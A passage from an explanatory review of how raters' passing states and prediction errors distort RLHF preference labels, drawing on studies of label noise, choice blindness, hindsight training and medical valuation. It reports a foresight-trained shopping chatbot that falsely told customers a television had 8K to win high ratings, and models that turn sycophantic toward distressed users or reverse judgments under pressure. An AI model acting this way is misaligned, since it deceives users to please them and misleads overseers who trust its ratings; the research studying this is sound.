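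*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI answers. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical answers at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person probably had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A passing mood could influence which impression comes to mind, but the analysis didn't include raters' moods.

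They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Some requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of raters' scores for such pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, so their inconsistency doesn't average out like random noise. But the scale could produce some of this pattern. A strict rater who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so she will look more reliable than a lenient rater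 who uses the whole scale. The analysis also doesn't show which majority was right, and the researchers leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients at the time instead of what helps them later. This is close to the problem projection bias would cause, but their evidence consists of ratings given at the time, with no follow-up on whether the advice helped.

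### Language models in the role of moody raters

*It's Up to Interpretation*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used language models to simulate annotators in different emotional states, which is much easier than recruiting people in different moods. The simulated states led to different preferences. Pooling the labels concealed these differences, and the usual measures of annotator agreement could not distinguish them from random noise.

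The result about agreement measures is useful even though the raters were artificial, because a measure that only counts disagreements doesn't show what caused them. A developer could see the same figure whether raters were careless or half of them were sad.

The result about preferences is weak evidence about people. A model instructed to be sad can imitate how sad people write, but it has no tiredness or hunger of its own to distort its judgment. If it prefers gentler answers when playing a sad rater, that may only reflect a common belief about sad people. The size of the effect may also depend on which model is used.

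Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, found such a dependence. They gave GPT-4o and two smaller models psychological profiles, such as an anxious person with little confidence or a driven and assertive one, and told them to answer questions as that person. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, varied its answers to the same question most. Its answers with different profiles or none had an average similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-14B. Descriptions of a user's mood can have uneven effects too. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), telling Gemini about the user's recent mood often made it 22 to 45 percentage points more likely to switch from a partly agreeing or disagreeing stance to a neutral one.

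Simulated raters would be more convincing if models reliably predicted people's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 saw the participant's question, both answers and the relevant personal information. It correctly predicted clear preferences 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the non-personalised answer. In a version that averaged over answer order, the model chose the personalised answer in 67% of comparisons, while participants chose it in 45%.

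### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Raters may explain a wrong preference label without noticing the mistake. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices in writing. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the participant had selected. Participants pointed this out in only 9% of the 200 cases and apparently missed the swap in the rest. One participant rejected an answer that contained factual errors, then immediately praised it as "specific and accurate" when asked to explain the choice.

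Psychologists call this choice blindness. The rate is similar to the 87% in an earlier experiment with photographs of faces. Some people may have noticed a swap and said nothing. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including some who mentioned them only in a questionnaire afterwards.

The swaps came after the choices, so they don't show that mood, hunger or anything else affected what people chose. They do suggest that asking raters to justify their labels is a poor way to find errors. It should be even less effective at detecting projection bias, because the label matches what the rater sincerely predicts.

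Wu then tested whether language models, which many developers use as judges, would do better. The fifteen models, all older than today's leading ones, first chose between two answers and were then calmly and falsely told that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on rereading the reasons in their first reply. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. That increase was extreme, and only four models accepted the claim significantly more often without their reasons.

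Pressure from the user changed a model's choice far more often than a false statement did. When the user said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched to it 91% of the time. A model judge doesn't get hungry or tired, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that it can pass on a bias from the labels it was trained on.

In the third experiment, Wu tested how incorrect labels affect a reward model. The data came from about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had released. Wu reversed a random share of the labels and trained two reward models on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The smaller model's margin (the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers) halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed, while the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

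Accuracy is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose in comparisons it hasn't seen. It changed little over much of that range. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer answer A 73% of the time, which gives it a one-point lead in score. Randomly reversing 23% of the labels lowers that share to about 62%, which halves the lead. But A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Random reversals bring every preference closer to 50%, but they can't change which answer is preferred unless more than half of the labels are reversed.

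The lost margin still affected which answers the reward models selected. Wu had them choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and used the model trained on the original labels to judge their choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased. With half the labels reversed, the selected answers were no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Because the judging model was trained on the original labels, this test would miss any bias the original raters shared.

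Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This matters for projection bias, which should change labels most often when two answers are close in value.

Wu's experiment shows that errors in labels can go undetected, but Wu added the errors deliberately, so it is not evidence that projection bias is among them. Random reversals also imitate projection bias poorly, because projection bias would push all the cold raters towards the beach. A shared bias like this can reverse a ranking, and accuracy on the raters' labels would then favour the wrong reward model. In the January example, raters chose the beach 52% of the time, so a reward model that ranked the beach first would agree with new labels from those raters more often than one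 that correctly ranked the lakes first. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk identify the same problem for any state that raters share. Developers could avoid it by checking the reward model's scores against judgments from people who have experienced the results, which is the idea behind hindsight training.

### The same answer for a different user

A user's state can also enter a reward model through the request itself. Harry and colleagues had GPT-4o write one answer to each of 127 questions, and three public reward models scored these answers. The reward models first saw only the question and answer, and then saw them again with each of six psychological profiles of the user. The table shows how far the profiles moved the scores, in standard deviations:

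| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user | Range across all six profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

One reward model scored identical answers higher when the user was distressed, while the other two scored them lower. Harry and colleagues conclude that training with ArmoRM would teach an assistant to prioritise vulnerable users, and that training with Skywork would do the opposite.

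That conclusion goes beyond the data. Every figure compares a profile with no profile, and DeBERTa and Skywork lowered their scores by similar amounts for all six profiles. They may have reacted to the long psychological description in the request, regardless of its content. ArmoRM distinguished more clearly between a distressed user and a driven one.

Training also depends on how a reward model compares different answers to the same request, so a profile that lowered every score equally would have no effect. Harry and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so they couldn't test whether a profile changed how the model ranked answers.

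The profiles also may not capture passing states well. Harry and colleagues built them from Reddit posts and found that about 73% of the variation was between posts by the same person, which they attribute mostly to context. But their two methods of measuring a given trait from a post barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.06. The methods agreed better on the overall shape of a profile, but some of the variation within each person could still be measurement error.

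Harry and colleagues treat any change in the score as a fault, on the principle that an answer's quality shouldn't depend on who the user is. This principle doesn't suit advice whose value depends on the user's state. Six hours of revision a day should score higher for a rested student than for a tired one. Scoring both the six-hour and three-hour timetables for each student would be a better test. It could show whether the reward model adjusts too little for tiredness, as it would if it had learned from raters with projection bias.

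## Training experiments: does the error reach the model's behaviour?

There is no direct test, and the closest training experiment involves a different mistake about the future. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of chatbots, one trained on ratings that customers gave before finding out how good the advice was, and the other on ratings given afterwards. The customers' tastes didn't change in between, so their mistake wasn't projection bias. But the experiment follows a prediction error from the ratings, through training, to the people who take the chatbot's advice.

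### Ratings given before and after the outcome

The main task was online shopping. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and would like the cheapest one that has it. The shop offers three televisions. The chatbot has a table of each television's price and eight features, with some entries marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot about them. Liang and colleagues built similar tasks about choosing restaurants and online courses.

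They scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, televisions A and C both had 8K resolution, but A cost $1,860 and C cost $1,438, so buying A scores 0.77 and buying C scores 1.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy, and then judged which shop had served it better. In one condition, it judged the shops immediately, giving a foresight rating. In the other, it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight.

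They define a person's utility as the sum of what she gets out of each later moment, with distant moments counting for less:

U = Σ γᵗ r(wₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here wₜ is the condition of the world at time t, aₜ is what she does, r is the value of that moment to her, γ is a discount factor below 1, and θ represents her preferences. The foresight value of a conversation is the average of U over the conditions of the world she considers possible when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the same average over the conditions a separate "world model" simulates. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by claiming a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't improve the simulated television.

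Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings come closer to the ideal as hindsight covers a longer period. If the rater sees the first N periods, the unseen future can shift a comparison by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of r. If γ is 0.9 a month and each month is worth between 0 and 1, a year of hindsight leaves out up to 2.5 of a possible 10 points, and three years leave out up to 0.2. One look at the outcome is enough to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but judging career advice might take years of hindsight.

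The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the usual steps of RLHF, with a reward model that scores new answers as the chatbot writes them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly, so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred answers than the rejected ones. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model:

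| Training method | Ratings used | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Foresight | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With foresight ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, because no other outcome scores below 0. The chatbot had learned to say what would please customers. In the television example, its table listed no resolution for B, the cheapest set at $1,010. It told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

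Foresight training also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks. In the shopping task, PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because PPO keeps rewarding new answers while DPO learns from a fixed set. The harm also extended somewhat beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after foresight training but was 58% after hindsight training.

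PPO with hindsight still produced a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, so the simulator didn't have to be a strong model. Partial hindsight was still limited because customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model when a suitable one was available for $770. The customer would have been satisfied with the purchase and never known about the cheaper one.

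### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots, both Llama-3-8B models trained by DPO, on 200 people. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase. The regret rate was calculated from those choices.

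| | Chatbot trained on foresight ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the foresight-trained chatbot, people's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well those people had done.

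The reported p-values for the differences in utility and hindsight ratings are about 4 × 10⁻⁸. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers prepared in advance, so it is closer to ten comparisons than to 200 independent ones. The direction of the result is still fairly secure, because the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios.

These 200 people only tested the chatbots. The training labels all came from Llama-3.1-70B. As a check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios, and Llama preferred the same shop as the majority every time. That is reassuring, but a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about 6% of the time. A majority vote also hides differences between individual raters, including any caused by a passing state such as hunger.

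### False beliefs and changing tastes

The shopper wants 8K resolution both before and after she buys the television. She makes a factual mistake because the chatbot misinformed her. Liang and colleagues' formula also assumes that her preferences θ don't change over time, and its foresight value applies the true r to every condition of the world she considers possible. She can therefore be wrong about what the world is like but not about how much she will enjoy a given outcome. The January rater can know the facts about August and still misjudge how much they will enjoy an outcome then.

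Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem, which they call human misprediction, from the one studied by Lang and colleagues, in which raters can't see everything the assistant did. The two problems barely differ in the shopping task, because the television's resolution is already settled when the customer gives her rating and she can't see it.

The difference between facts and tastes affects what an assistant would learn. The shopping chatbot earned high ratings by making false claims, which anyone with the feature table could detect. An assistant trained on ratings from people who felt cold could recommend the beach without saying anything untrue, so honesty checks wouldn't reveal the problem. The harm from projection bias would probably also be smaller. The shoppers had no other source of information about the features, so the chatbot could mislead them completely, whereas projection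 bias would mostly change choices between answers of similar value.

The experiment does support the idea that training passes on shared errors. The shoppers' mistakes all rewarded the same behaviour, unlike the random label reversals in Wu's experiment, and training made that behaviour much more common. It is reasonable to expect projection bias to have the same effect when most raters are in a similar state, but only by analogy. The shopping task would test this more directly if customers saw the whole feature table but rated the advice in a different state from the one in which they would use the product.

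Some research has used people's predictions about others in reinforcement learning, though the predictions were about behaviour, not enjoyment. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital programmes that encourage healthier behaviour, used human raters' predictions of how people described in short scenarios would act. Language models made similar predictions, and the policies built from them performed as well as those built from the raters' predictions. Both sets of predictions differed from what people really did. The researchers attributed this difference to a gap between imagining a behaviour and doing it, which is close to the idea behind projection bias. But some raters said they needed to know more about the people in the scenarios, so missing information could also explain the difference.

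### Where a model's human-like biases come from

If a finished assistant recommended hot beaches to cold users, the cause might be its raters or its pretraining, the model's initial training on text. Pretraining is a possible cause because people planning summer holidays in winter wrote some of that text.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these causes for a range of other biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example instructions and answers that the models' developers had used for fine-tuning, the later stage that makes a model follow requests. They trained each model on each set three times, with different random settings. To measure 32 biases, they compared answers to a neutral question with answers to a version containing something that should be irrelevant. For example, a model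 might be asked whether it would allocate more than 74% of a budget to some purpose before choosing the percentage. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

Fine-tuning still had large effects on some biases. One test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, used a scale from −1 to 1. T5 scored −0.03 before its original fine-tuning and 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32.

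A newer comparison also points to pretraining. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise flawed research proposals. The pretrained version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B identified 19.0% of the proposals that experts considered unsound, and the fine-tuned version identified 19.2%, so both were far too optimistic and fine-tuning had made almost no difference. A harsher prompt raised the figures to 98.7% and 89.3%, but both versions then rejected most of the sound proposals too. The comparison covers only one model, and the model's optimism about research may have little in common with a bias in predicting tastes.

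In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) instead point to fine-tuning. They studied two biases in answers to moral dilemmas: a preference for doing nothing, and a tendency to change the answer depending on whether the question calls for a yes or a no. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models were also more willing than people to endorse altruistic choices, such as donating money, possibly because they were trained to be helpful and harmless.

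The two findings can be reconciled. Itzhak and colleagues compared the influence of different fine-tuning data with that of different pretraining, but every model they compared had received some fine-tuning. A bias could therefore appear only after fine-tuning, as Cheung and colleagues' explanation requires, while its form depends mostly on pretraining. Neither result is much evidence about raters, because Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned on example answers, not preference labels, and "fine-tuning" in general covers both.

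Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, conjecture that RLHF makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. They gave language models classic questions from research on human biases and found opposite trends for preferences and beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like, irrational answers to four of six questions about preferences, compared with one of six for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered all ten questions about beliefs, such as judgments of probability, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two correctly. Bini and colleagues didn't test their conjecture, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Projection bias is a mistaken belief about a preference, so it is also unclear which trend it would follow.

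Models can also copy a bias from a description of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is just a preference for more money, and then favoured Tenits themselves. In another study, the models read scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias. The stronger the loss aversion in the paper, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were. These effects came from text in the prompt, not from training, but if pretraining works similarly, a model could pick up projection bias from the research literature about it.

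Reward models can acquire a bias that their raters don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as flattery and vagueness had an average correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. So finding projection bias in an assistant wouldn't be enough to show that the raters caused it. To test that, the developer would have to train copies of the same pretrained model on labels from raters in different states and compare the results.

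### Tests on the models themselves

A language model has no bodily state to project, but its predictions of a user's future tastes could still be too close to her present ones. A simple test would be to tell a model that a user is shivering in January and ask how much she will enjoy a hot beach in August. No one seems to have published a test of this kind.

The nearest equivalent, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), concerns preferences that have already changed. It simulates six months of conversations between an assistant and each of 360 users. Life events change some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a restaurant owner likes soothing stories when she is upset, but comes to prefer step-by-step plans after a series of events including a fire at her restaurant. The model being tested then has to choose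 the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits the old preference.

All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, compared with an expected 25%. Longer memory wouldn't solve this. When Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, the models answered 27% and 58% correctly. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised those figures by 22 and 11 percentage points. People can usually work out the change. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of a sample of 60 questions.

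The models' errors are in the same direction as projection bias, but the average excess is only about four percentage points and has other explanations. The outdated reply is the only wrong answer that matches something the user once wanted, so a model that retains the preference but doesn't account for the significance of the event would tend to choose it. Li and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't show where the errors come from.

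Another possible sign of projection bias, based on the earlier derivation, is an assistant that adapts too little to users' circumstances. In the experiment with psychological profiles, Harry and colleagues found that adding any profile changed the models' answers, but the differences between profiles fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Because the smallest model adapted most, they suspect that alignment training makes models less flexible. But the three models came from different developers and differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of any kind of training.

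The most useful part of HorizonBench for this question may be its survey data. To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as liking spicy food, and predicted how they would rate them at every later survey. About 87% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training, so the participants resemble actual raters much more closely than the office workers and students in most of the earlier experiments do.

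Li and colleagues point out that these data allow a direct test of projection bias, which would make people's forecasts flatter than their later ratings, but they don't report the result of such a test. Flat forecasts alone would not be convincing, because people can't foresee every change. If someone's liking for spicy food is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, her best forecast is no change. A better test would be whether forecasts made when a person's rating was unusually high or low for her stayed too close to that rating. Even that would show only how raters predict their own tastes, not whether the error affects their labels or a model trained on those labels.

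### Softer judgments for unhappy users

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressed raters favour comforting answers. If these raters also overestimate how much they will value comfort later, an assistant trained on their ratings might learn to avoid criticising distressed users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* describes behaviour consistent with this, but the study involved no training and no human preference labels.

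The researchers showed seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first judged the post as a story about someone else, then replied to it as if the user had written it. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, its reply to the user often did not imply this. This happened for 27.7% of such posts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.3% with Llama 3.3. Changes in the other direction were rare. In one post, a juror boasted about helping to convict an old college acquaintance without admitting that they knew each other. One model called this highly unethical when judging the story, but told the user that the trial must have been a surprising and intense experience.

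Part of this gap may come from the instructions, because the models were explicitly asked to comment on the narrator's behaviour in the first case, while the user's message in the second contained only the post. The effect of mood is better evidence, because the post stayed the same and only the information about the user's feelings changed. With this information, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave sycophantic replies to these posts 17 to 25 percentage points more often. Across the models, loneliness and distress tended to have the largest effects.

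Raters' projection bias is only one possible reason for this. Developers may want their models to be gentle with unhappy people, and pretraining text contains many examples of tact. The softer reply may also sometimes be better, if a lonely user would stop listening to a harsher one. The study didn't follow users to find out which reply they were glad of later. It also tested only finished models, so it can't show whether preference training made them more responsive to mood.

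## Corrections that change how and when people are asked

Projection bias causes no error when a person's present state matches her later one, however large her α, because her tastes will be the same. Developers could therefore keep some of the error out of the labels by choosing when raters work or whom they ask, without changing how they train the model. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from medicine, where researchers ask the public how bad an illness would be.

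### Asking in the state that matters

A summer holiday is taken in August heat, so a developer could send January's holiday requests to raters in Australia, where it is summer, or hold them until August. This kind of matching worked well in the counting experiment, where the average guess was almost right when predictors and workers were both fresh or both tired.

A mismatch can make a large difference in medicine. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Slevin and colleagues, who asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to gain three months of life. 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. If those answers were preference labels, the Bradley-Terry formula would score accepting treatment 2.2 points below refusing it for the healthy raters and 0.3 points below for the patients. Some of the gap may exist because people already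 in treatment were always readier to accept it.

Matching doesn't require more labels, but it limits who can provide them and when. It is easy for meal plans, because a developer can schedule the work before or after lunch. For advice about an illness that one rater in fifty has, the developer would have to screen about fifty people to find each suitable rater. The developer also needs to know what state the user will be in, and many requests don't include that information.

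Some advice has to work in several states. A student will follow her revision timetable on both rested and tired days, so asking the same rater on both kinds of day and averaging the two predictions removes the bias in the earlier example. The holiday always happens in August, so the same method only halves the error there. With α = 0.4, raters give the lakes a lead of −0.1 when they are cold and the correct 0.5 when they are hot, for an average of 0.2.

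Asking raters the same question again can also show whether their states affect their labels, but only if the developer records those states. In the holiday example, raters choose the lakes 47.5% of the time when cold and 62.2% when hot. If each rater answers once in each state, about 51% will contradict themselves. But 47% would do so even if they were hot both times, because Bradley-Terry choices are partly random. Counting contradictions would therefore reveal very little about the effect of raters' states. Comparing how often raters choose the lakes in each state would reveal a gap of nearly 15 points, and about 175 independent labels per state would be enough to detect it four times out of five.

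This method at least doubles the number of labels, and the sessions need to be far enough apart for the rater's state to change. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study of 168 cancer patients receiving end-of-life care, whose will to live fluctuated by an average of 30% over 12 hours and more than 60% over 30 days. Asking patients twice in one afternoon would have missed most of that variation. A longer gap also makes raters less likely to remember and repeat their first answer.

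### Waiting before a judgment counts

A waiting period gives a temporary state time to fade. In an early version of their paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) suggested mandatory cooling-off periods for some consumer decisions, and many American states already make couples wait after they file for marriage or divorce. The suggestion follows from the model of projection bias, so it isn't separate evidence that waiting works.

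In the earlier tent example, the shopper overpays on a day when she is unusually enthusiastic. Having to confirm the purchase a week later would usually stop her, because on an ordinary day she would value the tent at 100, below its price of 120. This requirement can also block good purchases. If the tent cost 90 and she had to confirm on a day when it appealed to her half as much as usual, she would value it at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 and cancel.

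A rater choosing between two answers has no equivalent of keeping her money. If her second judgment replaces the first, the label reflects her state a week later. For a paid rater who works at fixed times, that state may be no better than the first. Waiting should help more with voluntary ratings, because users may press the thumbs-up button when they are unusually excited. A developer could ask them the next day whether they still agree with their rating. If half of them didn't reply, the developer would need twice as many initial ratings, and the people who replied might differ from those who didn't.

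A day's delay won't help someone planning in January for a summer holiday, because she will still be cold tomorrow. It won't help with slow changes either, such as getting used to an illness.

### Prompts to think about adaptation

Researchers have tried to improve predictions about illness by reminding people that they adapt. In *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2005), participants rated life with paraplegia higher after thinking about an upsetting event in their own past and how their feelings about it had changed. Prompts to think about the rest of a patient's life, described earlier, lowered the ratings.

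Later studies of the adaptation exercise had mixed results. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, asked 359 people to compare programmes that would save the lives of different groups, such as healthy people or people with paraplegia. The exercise raised the value they placed on saving people who already had paraplegia (p = 0.03) and people who would develop it (p = 0.05). It also brought the two values to within 2% of each other, which makes sense if participants had previously been thinking mostly about the shock of becoming paralysed.

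But a larger study with different questions found that the exercise had no effect. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, asked 1,117 Americans about paraplegia, amputation below the knee, colostomy and severe pain. Participants said either how much of their life they would give up or what risk of death they would accept to avoid each condition. A conference summary by Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005) reports p = 0.20 for the exercise. If answers had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the scale from death to full health, a study of this size would probably have detected an effect of 0.04. For comparison, healthy people in the study described earlier underestimated life on dialysis by 0.17.

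The researchers suspect that the exercise changes how people imagine life with an illness but not what they would give up to avoid it. If so, the exercise might change how a rater describes an outcome without changing which answer she prefers.

More specific information seems to work better. For *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010) interviewed 200 people in South Yorkshire about mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis. Half of them valued the three conditions before and after listening to recordings of real patients. One patient described hiding her pain from her family, and another had worked up to swimming a mile. The interviewers asked how many years in full health would be as good as 25 years with the condition, so an answer of 20 years gives a value of 20/25, or 0.8. People also rated the conditions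 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the average values rose after the recordings (p < 0.01).

People may have raised their values to please the interviewer. To check this, the researchers compared this group's second answers with the first answers of the other 100 participants, who heard the recordings before valuing anything. The answers didn't differ significantly, so people weren't changing their answers just because they were asked twice. But an interviewer played the recordings to both groups, so a wish to please could have raised both sets of answers. The recordings also came from a website meant to support patients, and may have made adaptation sound easier than it is.

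The interviews lasted an average of 46.9 minutes, and each participant could keep £10 or donate it to charity. Covering three levels of one illness therefore took about 156 hours of interviews and £2,000, excluding the interviewers' pay. A developer could reuse the recordings for every request about arthritis, but would need new ones for other topics, such as careers and holidays.

Reminders about adaptation can also overcorrect predictions. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve more than it did. In contrast, *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* found that patients with spinal cord injuries seemed to predict their adaptation accurately early in rehabilitation, when asked about trading years of life for health. That conclusion is tentative, but neither result suggests that such patients need a reminder,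 and a prompt that improves a healthy rater's prediction could make a patient's worse.

Prompts to widen people's attention also work in some settings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that when football fans first thought about other things that would occupy them, they predicted that a win or loss would affect their happiness less. A football result leaves the rest of a fan's week unchanged, but paraplegia affects many ordinary activities, so thinking about a normal day may remind people of what would become harder. A developer would therefore need to test each prompt on the kind of decision it is meant to improve.

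### Asking someone who is already there

Instead of imagining an outcome, a rater can use a report from someone who has experienced it. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), where 25 students predicted how they would react to a five-minute speed date and 88 predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation. Before the speed date, some women saw the man's profile and photograph, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment far more accurately, according to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010).

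The students expected the profile to be more useful, and women in both groups still wanted a profile for their next date. Raters who see a holiday plan alongside reports from past visitors may also trust their own impression of the plan over the reports, so a developer might do better to use the visitors' reports as the labels.

How well this works depends on how similar people's tastes are. Suppose people's enjoyment of the Spanish beach in August averages 4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. One visitor's report will typically miss another person's enjoyment by about 2.1 points, and the average of ten reports will miss by about 1.6. The January rater with α = 0.5 predicted 6.5 for a beach that was worth 4 to her, an error of 2.5 points, so even one report would usually be more accurate than her own prediction, though it might not be for someone with very unusual tastes.

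People choose their holidays, whereas the women on speed dates didn't choose the men they met. Those who go to southern Spain in August probably like heat more than most, so their reports would make the beach look better than it would be for an average user. It would help to ask people who have tried both holidays, but there will be few of them. For new or highly personal plans, there may be no past visitors to ask.

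The reports also need to be recent. "People are very poor at remembering how happy they were," Gilbert told Harvard Magazine. Collecting reports at the right time takes effort, but a developer could reuse each one for many similar requests.

Telling raters to think about the user instead of themselves would probably help less. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to consider how someone else would react to testicular cancer or a son's near-fatal birth. Men reading about the birth and women reading about the cancer still said they had put themselves in the other person's place, with average ratings of 0.98 and 1.27 on a scale from −3 to 3. About half of all the students thought of a supposedly similar experience they had had, such as "Serious flu".

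### Whether knowledge or experience is enough

Most people know that they shouldn't shop when hungry, yet hunger still affected which snack the Amsterdam office workers chose for the following week. A lecture about the coffee mug effect didn't make students' predictions more accurate. Attempts to train people to imagine their future feelings more accurately have also largely failed, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*.

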